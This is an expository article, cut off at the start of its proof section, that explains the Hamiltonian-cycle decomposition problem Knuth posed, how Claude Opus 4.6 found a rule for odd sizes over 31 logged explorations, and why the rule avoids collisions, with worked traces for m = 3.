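# Claude's Cycles: the rule Claude Opus 4.6 found for Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle problem, and why it works

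## The problem Knuth posed

A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A familiar example is a knight's tour of the chessboard that ends one knight's move from where it began. In early 2026 Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, wanted to split each network in a family of three-dimensional networks into three such routes, with no link left over. He had worked on the problem for several weeks when Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the company Anthropic, found a short rule that solves it for every network in the family whose side is an odd number above 1. Filip Stappers, a friend of Knuth's, had given the model the problem. Knuth (2026) describes the discovery and proves that the rule works in *Claude's Cycles*, a note dated 28 February.

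### A grid that wraps around

The problem concerns a directed graph, or digraph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way links (arcs). The vertices are the m³ triples ijk in which i, j and k each run from 0 to m−1, where m is a whole number. Three arcs leave every vertex, and each increases a different coordinate by 1. Knuth calls this a "bump". The counting is mod m, which means that it wraps around, so bumping m−1 gives 0.

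One can picture the digraph as a cube of m × m × m points in which every arc runs forward along one of the three axes. An arc that leaves through the right-hand face re-enters through the left-hand face at the same height and depth, and the other two pairs of opposite faces join in the same way. Mathematicians call the resulting shape a torus, hence the title of Park's (2026) paper on the same problem, *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*. Because the cube has no real corners or edges, all vertices are alike, each with three arcs leaving and three arriving.

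When m = 3, the graph has 27 vertices and 81 arcs. The arcs from 000 lead to 100, 010 and 001. The arcs from 222 all wrap around to 022, 202 and 220.

A Hamiltonian cycle in this small digraph visits all 27 vertices, so it uses 27 arcs. Three such cycles that share no arcs use all 81. In the same way, for every m, three cycles of m³ arcs use all 3m³ arcs. Such a division of the arcs is called a decomposition, and Knuth wanted "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m above 2. Most of the difficulty is in finding a recipe that covers every size, since a list of arcs that works for m = 7 answers the question only for m = 7.

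### Six choices at every vertex

Each of the three cycles must leave each vertex exactly once, and only three arcs leave a vertex, so the cycles must divide those arcs among them, one each. Number the cycles 0, 1 and 2, and write 0 for bumping i, 1 for bumping j and 2 for bumping k. A string of three digits then records which arc each cycle takes at a vertex. For instance, 210 means that cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps i. There are six of these direction strings: 012, 021, 102, 120, 201 and 210.

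Proposing a decomposition therefore means picking one of six strings at each of the m³ vertices, which can be done in 6^(m³) ways. For m = 2 that is 1,679,616, which a computer can check in moments. For m = 3 it is 6²⁷, about 10²¹, and for m = 5 the number has 98 digits.

Nearly all of these assignments fail, and they can fail in two ways. The strings guarantee that each cycle leaves every vertex once, but a cycle may enter some vertices more than once and others not at all. Even a cycle that enters and leaves every vertex exactly once may form several separate loops instead of the single loop of m³ steps that the problem requires.

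The simplest assignment uses the string 012 at every vertex. Cycle 0 then always bumps i, so with m = 3 it runs from 000 to 100 to 200 and back to 000, missing the other 24 vertices. Since j and k never change, there is one such loop for each pair of values of j and k. In general, cycle 0 consists of m² loops of length m, and cycles 1 and 2 split in the same way along their own axes. Each cycle still enters every vertex exactly once, even though it is split into separate loops.

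We could try to break up the short loops by changing a single string, at 000, from 012 to 102. Cycle 0 then bumps j at 000 and goes to 010. But it also arrives at 010 from 210, where it still bumps i. Two arcs of cycle 0 now enter 010 and none enters 100, so cycle 0 no longer enters every vertex exactly once.

Park calls any choice of strings a "direction assignment", and calls it a "coloring" only when each of the three cycles enters every vertex exactly once. To test for a coloring, one can check at each vertex that the three incoming arcs belong to three different cycles. But to count the loops, one has to follow the route all the way round, and a change of strings in one place can join or cut loops that run through distant parts of the cube.

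### Layers

Let s = (i+j+k) mod m, the remainder when the sum of the coordinates is divided by m. Every arc raises s by 1, mod m, whichever coordinate it increments. This holds even when a coordinate wraps around from m−1 to 0, because the sum then drops by m−1, which is equivalent to a rise of 1 mod m. With m = 3, for example, the arc from 222 to 022 takes the sum from 6 to 4, and so takes s from 0 to 1.

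The vertices that share a value of s form a layer. Each layer has m² vertices, because i and j can be chosen freely and together with s they determine k. With m = 3, the layer s = 0 consists of 000, 012, 021, 102, 111, 120, 201, 210 and 222. Every arc leads from one layer to the next, and from layer m−1 back to layer 0, so every route visits the layers in order and returns to its starting layer every m steps. Knuth's note calls a layer a "fiber", a term from Claude, which arrived at the same idea partway through its search.

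The layers confine the trouble with entries. All three arcs into a vertex come from the layer just before it, so whether two arcs of the same cycle collide depends on the strings in that layer and on nothing else. It also becomes easier to see how to change strings safely. Take m = 3 with 012 everywhere, and this time switch three strings to 102 together, at 000, 120 and 210. These are the vertices of layer 0 that have k = 0. Cycle 0 used to go from them to 100, 220 and 010. Now it goes to 010, 100 and 220, which are the same three vertices in another order, so nothing collides. Its route from 000 has changed a good deal, though:

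000 → 010 → 110 → 210 → 220 → 020 → 120 → 100 → 200 → 000

The switch merges three loops of length 3 into one of length 9, and it also gives cycle 1 a loop of length 9. A solution needs steps of this kind, although 9 is still far short of 27 and cycle 2 has not changed.

Any rule that solves the problem must vary the strings within at least one layer without causing a collision. Giving all the vertices of a layer the same string rules out collisions, because each cycle then moves the whole layer by the same bump. But if every layer is handled this way, the loops are too short. From any starting vertex, m steps take a route once through all the layers and bump i, j and k a fixed number of times each. After m such rounds, the number of bumps in each coordinate is a multiple of m, so the route is back where it began after at most m² steps, whereas a Hamiltonian cycle has m³.

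### Where the question came from

Knuth came across the problem while drafting a section on Hamiltonian paths and cycles for *The Art of Computer Programming*, the multi-volume treatise on algorithms he has been writing for decades. He posts drafts online. *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (Knuth, 2025), in its 4 December version, previews section 7.2.2.4 and opens with an appeal to readers. Knuth lists the exercises he believes are open research problems, says that the answers to other exercises contain more unsolved questions, and asks anyone who knows a solution to write to him. He also pays $2.56 to the first reader to report each error.

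Knuth had solved the case m = 3 of the digraph problem himself, and he recalls asking for a generalization as part of the answer to an exercise. Stappers, already a regular contributor to the draft, took up the problem. The draft credits him with an exercise on chess pieces that capture one another in a cycle, and with a share in the solution of another on knight's tours that circle the centre of the board.

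Stappers used a computer to find decompositions for every m from 4 to 16. At m = 16 the digraph has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs, and the number of possible assignments has more than three thousand digits, so he could not have tried them all. The solutions persuaded Knuth that decompositions very probably exist for every m above 2. But each solution applied to only one value of m, and together they didn't show how to construct a decomposition for m = 17. Knuth's question starts at m = 3 because Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that no decomposition exists for m = 2.

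### What earlier theorems covered

Graph theorists had studied Cartesian products of directed cycles for decades. A directed cycle of length n is a ring of n points, each with a one-way arc to the next. The product of two directed cycles is a rectangular grid that wraps around at its edges, with one arc to the right and one arc upward from every point. Knuth's digraph is the product of three directed cycles of equal length m.

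If the links run both ways, matters are comparatively easy. Anton Kotzig proved that the product of two undirected cycles always splits into Hamiltonian cycles, and Foregger extended this to products of several, as Park recounts. One-way arcs are less forgiving. The product of directed rings of lengths 2 and 3 has only six vertices, and it has no Hamiltonian cycle at all. Trotter and Erdös (1978), in *When the Cartesian product of directed cycles is Hamiltonian*, gave the exact condition. Let d be the greatest common divisor of the two lengths n₁ and n₂. A Hamiltonian cycle exists if and only if d is at least 2 and one can write d as a sum of two positive integers d₁ and d₂ such that d₁ has no common factor with n₁, and d₂ has none with n₂. (They were not the first. Austin, Gavlas and Witte (2001) point out that Rankin had implicitly given a condition thirty years earlier, in work that graph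 theorists overlooked.)

When both lengths are m the condition always holds, with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = m−1. A square grid can in fact do better and split completely into two Hamiltonian cycles. Let s be (i+j) mod m, and let one cycle bump i except when s = m−1, where it bumps j. With m = 3 this gives

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00

which visits all nine vertices. The other cycle takes the remaining arc at each vertex, and it too visits all nine. Keating (1985), in *Multiple-Ply Hamiltonian Graphs and Digraphs*, determined in general which products of two directed cycles split into two Hamiltonian cycles.

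The shortcut of using one string per layer therefore works in two dimensions but fails in three, because the layers of the cube are larger. A layer of the square has only m vertices, so a route that returns to the layer m times before closing can visit all of them. A layer of the cube has m² vertices, but with one string per layer the route still closes after at most m returns, so it can't visit them all.

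Stephen Curran and David Witte showed that a product of three or more directed cycles always has a Hamiltonian cycle, provided each factor has length at least 2. Their theorem covers Knuth's digraph for every m above 1, but it supplies only one cycle, and Knuth needed three. Removing that cycle leaves two arcs out of every vertex, and these may well not divide into two more Hamiltonian cycles. When m = 2 they never do, because the digraph has no decomposition into three Hamiltonian cycles.

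The closest published result was about paths. A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex once but need not return to its start, which makes it easier to find than a cycle. Darijani, Miraftab and Morris (2025), in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles*, proved that the product of two directed cycles always contains two Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common, which answered a question J. A. Gallian asked in 1985. They proved the same for products of four or more. For three factors, the number in Knuth's problem, some cases stayed open until *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs* settled them in May 2026. Even a complete theorem of this kind would not have answered Knuth's question, because it guarantees only two paths and he wanted three cycles that together use every arc. Such a decomposition into cycles does give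 three Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common, because removing one arc from each cycle leaves a path.

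## How Claude reached the rule in thirty-one explorations

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words. Knuth records that the prompt was two sentences long and contained a description of the digraph and the request quoted earlier for a general decomposition. Stappers asked for a construction, not a proof.

Stappers also required Claude to keep a log. Claude wrote and ran Python programs with names of the form exploreXX.py, and after every run it had to update a file called plan.md "before doing anything else". The public account of the search is based on the log entries that Knuth chose to quote or summarise, which cover about half of the 31 explorations.

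In the log, Claude first restated the problem as finding a function, sigma, that assigns one of the six direction strings (a permutation of 0, 1 and 2) to every vertex. It then tried using only three of the strings, 012, 120 and 201. With these, a single number g (0, 1 or 2) specifies the string at each vertex, and cycle c bumps coordinate (c + g) mod 3. Claude tested linear formulas for g, such as i + 2j mod 3, and some quadratic ones, but none worked.

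None of the 27 linear formulas works for m = 3. If g = i, for example, cycle 0 bumps i where i = 0 and j where i = 1, so it runs from 000 to 100, 110, 120 and back to 100, which it has now entered from two different vertices. Twenty-one of the formulas produce collisions like this one. The other six avoid collisions but give loops of at most nine steps.

In exploration 2, Claude tried to solve m = 3 by brute force, using a depth-first search that chooses the string at one vertex after another and backs up whenever it gets stuck. There were 6²⁷ possible assignments, and Claude found the search too slow "without good pruning".

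### Serpentines

Claude next dropped a dimension and looked at the m × m grid, where there are only i and j to bump. Exploration 3 found that one can bump i m−1 times, bump j once, and repeat this m times to obtain a Hamiltonian cycle. Claude named the pattern a serpentine. It is the same cycle that split the square grid above, and numbering the nine vertices for m = 3 in the order of the visits shows how it works:

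| | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| j = 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| j = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The route fills one row at a time. Each row starts one place further left than the row before it, wrapping around, so the last row ends in column 0 and the final bump of j leads back to the start. The arcs left over form the same pattern with i and j exchanged:

00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 10 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 20 → 00

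Knuth called this step "really impressive". Claude had recognised the grid as a Cayley digraph, meaning that the same few moves, here the two bumps, lead out of every vertex. It had also written the pattern for general m, although it still referred only to m = 3 in its log.

Exploration 4 carried the idea into three dimensions. The three-dimensional serpentine fills the plane k = 0 row by row, bumps k once, fills the next plane, and so on. For m = 3 it begins

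000 → 100 → 200 → 210 → 010 → 110 → 120 → 220 → 020 → 021

and it closes after 27 steps. Claude misplaced a bracket when it wrote down the formula, which as it stands describes only 15 steps for m = 3. Knuth corrected the slip and identified the sequence as the modular m-ary Gray code, a classical way of listing all strings of m-valued digits so that each differs from the last by a single bump. One can also describe the route vertex by vertex: it bumps i in every layer except s = m−1, and in that layer it bumps k where i = 0 and j everywhere else.

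Claude now had one Hamiltonian cycle and needed to form the other two from the remaining arcs, two at each vertex. It reported that these arcs had a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". In exploration 5 it found some cycles among them, but they didn't work.

In fact, no decomposition for any m can contain the serpentine. The serpentine leaves only m² arcs that bump i, one at each vertex of layer m−1. Suppose m = 3 and cycle 1 uses the arc from 002 to 102. The only other free arc into 102 comes from 101 by bumping k. Cycle 2 must use that arc, so cycle 1 has to bump i at 101. That arc leads to 201, and by the same reasoning cycle 1 must also bump i at 200. The chain continues through all nine vertices of the layer, so cycle 1 uses every remaining arc that bumps i. Cycle 2 then never changes i, so it cannot be Hamiltonian. The chain also runs through the whole layer for larger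 m.

### Working in layers

Several other approaches failed, including one that looked at the choices in layer m−1. Exploration 15 was more promising. In it, Claude found the division into layers and began to label vertices by i, j and s instead of i, j and k. In these coordinates, bumping i shifts the pair (i, j) by (1, 0), bumping j shifts it by (0, 1), and bumping k shifts it by (0, 0), because only the layer changes. The task is then to choose, for each i, j and s, which cycle makes which shift.

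This view reduces the problem from m³ vertices to the m² in layer 0. The return map takes each vertex of layer 0 to the one where the same cycle next enters that layer, m steps later. Park proves that a cycle that enters every vertex once is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map runs through all m² vertices of layer 0 in a single loop.

Claude first tried strings that depend on the layer alone, shifting 012 by one place from each layer to the next. Like every rule with one string per layer, this gives loops that are too short. For m = 3 it is the same as the linear formula g = i + j + k, which had already failed. A random local search found decompositions for m = 3, but Claude saw no general pattern in them.

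In exploration 18, Claude wrote the layer framework as a program and ran an exhaustive backtracking search at m = 3. Backtracking abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks a rule, so one early collision eliminates every assignment that contains it. The search found a valid decomposition in 0.1 seconds, after examining 10,932 partial assignments. Claude had given up on the same task in exploration 2. In the solution, all nine vertices of layer 0 had the same string.

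By exploration 20 Claude had a decomposition for m = 4, again with one layer that used a single string throughout. It found this one by simulated annealing, a method that suits problems with too many possibilities to search in full (m = 4 has 6⁶⁴ assignments, about 10⁵⁰). Annealing starts from a random assignment and scores how badly it fails, which in this problem might mean counting the collisions and the surplus loops. The program then makes small random changes. It keeps every change that improves the score, and it keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The number T is called the temperature, because the method is named after the slow cooling of metal, and it starts high and falls slowly. The search can therefore leave an assignment that no single change would improve early on, but later it rarely accepts a change that worsens the score.

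In exploration 21, Claude returned to the two-dimensional serpentine, this time to move within the layers. The serpentine shifts (i, j) by (0, 1) if i + j is m−1 mod m, and by (1, 0) otherwise. In the square grid, i + j was the layer number, but each layer of the cube contains vertices with every value of i + j, so the serpentine now varies the strings within a layer, as any solution must. Claude tried making the same choice at every vertex of layer 0 and using a version of the serpentine in all the other layers. This looked promising if and only if m was odd, which was the first sign in the quoted entries that odd and even sizes behave differently.

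Larger annealing experiments then produced more solutions, including some for m = 4, 6 and 8, but each solution was only a list of strings for one size, much like the ones Stappers already had. After exploration 25, Claude concluded that annealing "cannot give a general construction" and that it needed "pure math."

### A near miss

Claude now considered setting the layers aside to "think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". In exploration 27 it took the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and made cycles 1 and 2 by rotating the coordinates, so that j takes the place of i in cycle 1 and k takes it in cycle 2. Claude tested every m from 3 to 9 and found that all three cycles were Hamiltonian. This holds for every m, because the three are the same Gray code with the coordinates renamed. But together they did not use every arc exactly once, because at 3(m−1) vertices, all in layer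 m−1, two cycles used the same arc. For m = 9 that is 24 of the 729 vertices.

The count of 3m−3 conflicting vertices follows from the description of the serpentine. Outside layer m−1, the three cycles follow the string 012 and never conflict. Inside it, cycle 0 bumps j except where i = 0, where it bumps k. By rotation, cycle 1 has its exceptions where j = 0 and cycle 2 where k = 0. A vertex in this layer with no zero coordinate gets the string 120, so the cycles don't conflict there. At 011 with m = 3, however, cycle 0 makes its exception and bumps k, cycle 1 bumps k as usual, and no cycle bumps j. Each of the three lines of exceptions has m vertices, and each pair of lines shares one vertex, so the lines cover 3m−3 vertices, all with a conflict.

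Claude could not resolve even these few conflicts, and exploration 29 showed that many plausible repairs were impossible. Knuth quotes the verdict that this "kills" the approach of a single layer plus rotation "entirely", but he does not give the working. A short argument shows why a single layer is not enough.

Suppose that every vertex outside layer m−1 has the string 012. Cycle 0 then bumps i at all m−1 steps between visits to layer m−1. If it bumped i in that layer too, it would return to its start after only m steps, so it must bump j or k at every vertex there. For the same reason, cycle 1 can't bump j in that layer, and cycle 2 can't bump k. Only the strings 120 and 201 satisfy all three conditions.

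Suppose a vertex has the string 120, so cycle 0 bumps j there. Bumping k from the vertex in the same layer whose j is one higher and whose k is one lower leads to the same next vertex. If that second vertex had the string 201, cycle 0 would enter the next vertex twice, so it must also have 120. By the same argument for cycle 1, the vertex whose k is one higher and whose i is one lower must have 120 too. Repeating these two moves reaches every vertex of the layer, so all of them have the same string. Each layer then has a single string, and the loops close after at most m² steps. So no choice of strings in layer m−1 can work, with or without the rotation, as long as the other layers keep 012.

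Claude concluded that the rule for choosing directions had to be free to take "different values across a rotation orbit", meaning at the three vertices ijk, jki and kij. Claude could then treat the three coordinates differently.

### One coordinate in each layer

Exploration 30 went back to a solution that annealing had produced in exploration 20. Claude noticed that within each layer the choice of string depended on only one coordinate. In layer 0 it depended on j, and in layers 1 and 2 it depended on i. (Knuth mentions no fourth layer here, so this may have been a solution for m = 3 and not the one for m = 4.)

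The observation was more useful than the solution itself, because a layer of this kind has a simple structure. Suppose the string in a layer depends only on j. Three arcs enter each vertex of the next layer. The arcs that bump i and k start from vertices with the same j as their target, while the arc that bumps j starts from a vertex where j is one lower. For the three arcs to belong to three different cycles, the same cycle must bump j at both values of j, and therefore throughout the layer. For each value of j, one can freely choose which of the other two cycles bumps i and which bumps k, and no combination of choices makes two arcs of the same cycle enter the same vertex.

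A layer therefore has 3 × 2^m safe patterns that depend on j alone. For m = 5 that is 96, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹ unrestricted ways to assign strings to the 25 vertices. The switch from 012 to 102 at the vertices with k = 0, which earlier merged three short loops into one, is the same type of pattern, with k in place of j.

These patterns also avoid the problem in exploration 27, where three cycles needed three different lines of exceptions in the same layer. Here only two cycles exchange directions in any one layer, so they need only one set of exceptions, and a different pair can exchange directions in another layer. A condition such as "j = m−1" can be applied for every m, unlike a table of strings for 64 particular vertices.

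In exploration 31 Claude turned this into a Python program. In each layer, the program's rule checks one coordinate and treats one value of that coordinate as exceptional. The program produced valid decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the largest of these graphs having 3,993 arcs. Claude wrote in its log, "All three cycles are Hamiltonian, all arcs are used, perfect decomposition!"

### The session and the news

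Claude produced the successful program about an hour into the session, after spending roughly two minutes on each exploration. Stappers told Knuth that Claude sometimes stopped on random errors and that some earlier search results were lost when he restarted it. He also had to remind Claude "again and again", after every two or three test programs, to document its progress, although he had told it to do so at the start.

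None of the interventions Knuth reports from this session supplied a mathematical idea. In *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, a reader, vaibhawvipul, writes that Stappers also gave Claude his data for sizes up to m = 16, which would have been a substantial head start. Knuth's note doesn't support this. He mentions those solutions only as the reason for believing that decompositions exist, and in the log he quotes, Claude finds its own solutions for small m. Knuth also doesn't identify the software Stappers used to run the model. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, wondered whether it was the ordinary chat website or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Readers disputed how much of the credit belongs to Claude.

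Knuth heard of the result on 27 February 2026, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. He opens his note, dated 28 February, by saying that he "learned yesterday" of the solution. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the opening on 3 March, and the technology blog Daring Fireball shared it on 8 March in *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026).

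## The rule, stated and traced by hand

The rule from exploration 31 follows the pattern Claude had noticed in exploration 30. Within each layer, the string depends on only one coordinate, which is j in layer 0 and i in every other layer. Layers 1 to m−2 all work the same way, so six cases cover every vertex for any m.

| Layer | Condition | String | Vertices at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 012 | 5 |
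| s = 0 | any other j | 210 | 20 |
| s from 1 to m−2 | i = m−1 | 201 | 15 |
| s from 1 to m−2 | any other i | 102 | 60 |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | 210 | 5 |
| s = m−1 | any other i | 120 | 20 |

The sum of the three coordinates mod m gives the layer, and the value of i or j, depending on the layer, then determines the string. For example, the vertex 301 at m = 5 has the sum 4, so it lies in the last layer. Its i is 3, which is not 0, so its string is 120. The first digit is 1, so cycle 0 bumps j and goes to 311. The second is 2, so cycle 1 bumps k and goes to 302. The third is 0, so cycle 2 bumps i and goes to 401.

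In each layer, only m vertices have the exceptional value of the tested coordinate, and they form a line that wraps around the grid. The other m² − m vertices share a default string. The m layers therefore contain m² exceptions, or one vertex in every m. At m = 5, 25 of the 125 vertices are exceptions. The share of vertices with the string 102, the default in the middle layers, grows with m and is about 97% at m = 101. The string 021 never occurs.

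### A bump rule for each cycle

The table gives the directions of all three cycles at one vertex. To follow a single cycle, it is easier to keep only that cycle's digit from each string:

| Layer | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | i if j = m−1, otherwise k | j | k if j = m−1, otherwise i |
| s from 1 to m−2 | k if i = m−1, otherwise j | i | j if i = m−1, otherwise k |
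| s = m−1 | k if i = 0, otherwise j | j if i = 0, otherwise k | i |

Cycle 1 has the simplest rule because it checks a coordinate only in the last layer, while cycle 0 checks one in every layer. In each row, exactly one cycle always bumps the same coordinate, and the other two cycles check that coordinate. We will use this fact when we discuss collisions.

Knuth also writes out the three rules separately. In his 6 March revision, the rule for cycle 1 has a misprint: it gives the middle layers as 0 < s < m+1, which wrongly includes layer m−1. The 16 March revision has the correct range, 0 < s < m−1.

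One round through the layers at m = 5 shows the rules at work. Starting from 000, the cycles take these five steps back to layer 0:

Cycle 0: 000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 031 → 032

Cycle 1: 000 → 010 → 110 → 210 → 310 → 311

Cycle 2: 000 → 100 → 101 → 102 → 103 → 203

The three middle steps of each round bump the same coordinate because none of the vertices they start from is exceptional in its layer. A larger m lengthens this middle stretch but doesn't change the rule.

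### Knuth's program

Knuth simplified Claude's Python program and converted it to 18 lines of C, which print the three cycles one after another. An outer loop sets c to 0, 1 and 2 in turn. For each c, the program starts at i = j = k = 0, then repeatedly prints the current vertex, computes s, chooses a string d and bumps one coordinate.

Three lines choose the string, one for each row of the table of bump rules. The line for layer 0 reads

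`if (s == 0) d = (j == m-1? "012" : "210");`

In C, a question mark after a condition introduces two alternatives, separated by a colon. The program takes the first if the condition holds and the second if not. The program then looks up d[c], the digit at position c of the string, counting from 0. If d is 210 and c is 0, the digit is 2, so the program bumps k with the instruction k = (k+1) % m, which sets k to the remainder when k+1 is divided by m.

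A counter t stops the loop after m³ steps. The program prints the starting vertex as well, so for m = 3 each cycle appears as a list of 28 vertices. (It prints coordinates in hexadecimal, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15, so every vertex takes just three characters up to m = 16.)

The program doesn't check whether a route is Hamiltonian. If a route closed early, the program would follow it round again, and the list could still end at 000. For example, with the string 012 at every vertex and m = 3, cycle 0 returns to 000 every three steps, and therefore also at step 27. To confirm that a route is Hamiltonian, one has to check that no vertex repeats before the end of the list.

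### All three cycles at m = 3

The smallest case has three layers of nine vertices, so it has only one middle layer. Each layer has three exceptional vertices. At this size, the same three digits can stand for a vertex or a string. For example, the vertex 012 has the string 210.

| Layer | Exceptional vertices | String | Other vertices | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 021, 120, 222 | 012 | 000, 012, 102, 111, 201, 210 | 210 |
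| 1 | 202, 211, 220 | 201 | 001, 010, 022, 100, 112, 121 | 102 |
| 2 | 002, 011, 020 | 210 | 101, 110, 122, 200, 212, 221 | 120 |

Knuth starts cycle 0 at 022, where i has just wrapped around to 0. The table below shows the same route, with one trip through the three layers in each column. The route runs down each column and continues at the top of the next. From 222, at the bottom of the last column, it returns to 022.

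| Cycle 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 022 | 001 | 010 | 121 | 112 | 100 | 220 | 202 | 211 |
| Layer 2 | 002 | 011 | 020 | 101 | 122 | 110 | 221 | 200 | 212 |
| Layer 0 | 000 | 012 | 021 | 111 | 102 | 120 | 201 | 210 | 222 |

At 022 the coordinates add up to 4, so s = 1. In this layer the exceptional value of i is 2, and here i = 0, so the string is 102. Its first digit is 1, so cycle 0 bumps j, which wraps around from 2 to 0 and gives 002. This vertex is in layer 2, where i = 0 is exceptional, so the string is 210 and cycle 0 bumps k to reach 000. Layer 0 tests whether j is 2. Here j is 0, so the string is again 210 and the next vertex is 001. The route continues to bump only j and k until it reaches 021. There s = 0 and j = 2, so the string is 012 and cycle 0 bumps i for the first time, moving to 121.

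The only other steps that bump i are those from 120 and 222, so the route visits all nine vertices with i = 0 in columns 1 to 3, the nine with i = 1 in columns 4 to 6, and the nine with i = 2 in columns 7 to 9.

Cycle 1 bumps j in layer 0 and i in layer 1. In layer 2 it bumps k, unless i = 0, when it bumps j. Starting from 000, and so with layer 0 at the top, this gives

| Cycle 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
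|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 000 | 111 | 222 | 012 | 120 | 201 | 021 | 102 | 210 |
| Layer 1 | 010 | 121 | 202 | 022 | 100 | 211 | 001 | 112 | 220 |
| Layer 2 | 110 | 221 | 002 | 122 | 200 | 011 | 101 | 212 | 020 |

For eight steps the route repeats the bumps j, i, k. The ninth step starts at 002, where i = 0, so cycle 1 bumps j instead of k and goes to 012. Without this exception, the route would have returned to 000 after nine steps. The other two exceptions, at 011 and 020, are at the bottom of columns 6 and 9.

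Cycle 2 always bumps i in layer 2. In layer 0 it bumps i unless j = 2, when it bumps k, and in layer 1 it bumps k unless i = 2, when it bumps j:

| Cycle 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 000 | 201 | 102 | 012 | 210 | 111 | 021 | 120 | 222 |
| Layer 1 | 100 | 001 | 202 | 112 | 010 | 211 | 022 | 121 | 220 |
| Layer 2 | 101 | 002 | 212 | 110 | 011 | 221 | 020 | 122 | 200 |

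Here the route bumps j rarely, only at 202, 211 and 220. In the last three columns, unlike the rest, the layer 0 vertices (021, 120 and 222) all have j = 2, so the route leaves each of them by bumping k.

Each table contains all 27 vertices, and its last vertex leads back to its first, so all three routes are Hamiltonian at m = 3. In *Validation and Mechanism Analysis for Claude's Cycles*, ontouchstart (2026) ran a version of the C program and printed the same three cycles for m = 3, along with much longer lists for larger odd m.

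The cycles divide the bumps very unevenly. Adding up the cases of the rule for m = 5 gives these totals:

| | Bumps of i | Bumps of j | Bumps of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 0 | 5 | 80 | 40 |
| Cycle 1 | 75 | 30 | 20 |
| Cycle 2 | 45 | 15 | 65 |

Every row adds up to 125 because each cycle takes one arc out of each vertex, and every column does because the grid has 125 arcs in each direction. Claude could not have found this rule while it was still making cycles 1 and 2 by rotating the coordinates of cycle 0, because all three rows would then contain the same three numbers in a different order.

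### Why no arcs collide

Every string is a permutation of 012, so each cycle leaves every vertex once, and the cycles together use each of the 3m³ arcs once. Each cycle must also enter every vertex once, which Claude's rule ensures by how the exceptional string in each layer differs from the default.

| Layer | Default | Exception | Same bump throughout the layer | What the other two cycles exchange |
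|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 210 | 012 | cycle 1 bumps j | i and k |
| s from 1 to m−2 | 102 | 201 | cycle 1 bumps i | j and k |
| s = m−1 | 120 | 210 | cycle 2 bumps i | j and k |

Each layer therefore has one of the safe patterns behind exploration 30, in which the string depends on one coordinate and the same cycle bumps that coordinate throughout the layer. In layer 0, for example, cycles 0 and 2 bump only i and k, so in each of these cycles the arcs from the line j = m−1 keep that value of j and can't collide with arcs from the rest of the layer.

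At m = 3 the exceptional line in layer 0 consists of 021, 120 and 222. This is where cycles 0 and 2 go from those vertices under the exceptional string, and where they would have gone under the default:

| From | Cycle 0, string 012 | Cycle 0, string 210 | Cycle 2, string 012 | Cycle 2, string 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 021 | 121 | 022 | 022 | 121 |
| 120 | 220 | 121 | 121 | 220 |
| 222 | 022 | 220 | 220 | 022 |

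Every column contains 022, 121 and 220. The exception changes which vertex leads to which, but the line as a whole still leads to the same three vertices.

The exchange has to cover the whole line. Suppose that layer 0 has the default string throughout and we exchange the directions of cycles 0 and 2 at 021 alone. Cycle 2 now goes from 021 to 022, but it already enters 022 from 222. We must also make the exchange at 222, which sends cycle 2 from there to 220. It already enters 220 from 120, so we must make the exchange at 120 too. This sends cycle 2 to 121, the vertex it stopped entering when we changed 021, so no further exchanges are needed.

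Park calls an exchange along a complete chain like this a Kempe swap, a term from graph colouring, and proves that it never causes a collision. In layer 0 the chain always runs through all m vertices with the same j, so m is the smallest number of vertices at which cycles 0 and 2 can exchange directions.

Park also gives a way to check entries with the return map, which records only where a route leaves layer 0 and where it comes back. If two routes of the same cycle enter the same vertex, they follow the same path from there and return to layer 0 at the same place. So if the return map sends every vertex of layer 0 to a different vertex, no two of these routes have met. Since all layers have the same size, the routes then fill every layer, and no collision can occur anywhere.

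### One route or several

The argument about collisions doesn't exclude a cycle that splits into several separate loops, and it doesn't use the fact that m is odd. It holds just as well for m = 4, where the rule gives cycle 0 this route:

000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 023 → 033 → 003 → 000

The route closes after 8 steps, so it visits only 8 of the grid's 64 vertices. The complete traces rule out such short loops for m = 3. For larger odd m, we still need to show that each of the three cycles is a single loop of m³ steps, which Stappers's tests and Knuth's proof address.

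## Stappers's tests and Knuth's proof

Claude had tested its Python program only up to m = 11. Stappers then ran it for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101 and got a perfect decomposition each time. The largest grid, at m = 101, has 1,030,301 vertices. The 50 grids together have about 13.5 million, so following all three cycles in every grid takes about 40.6 million steps, which is a small job for a computer.

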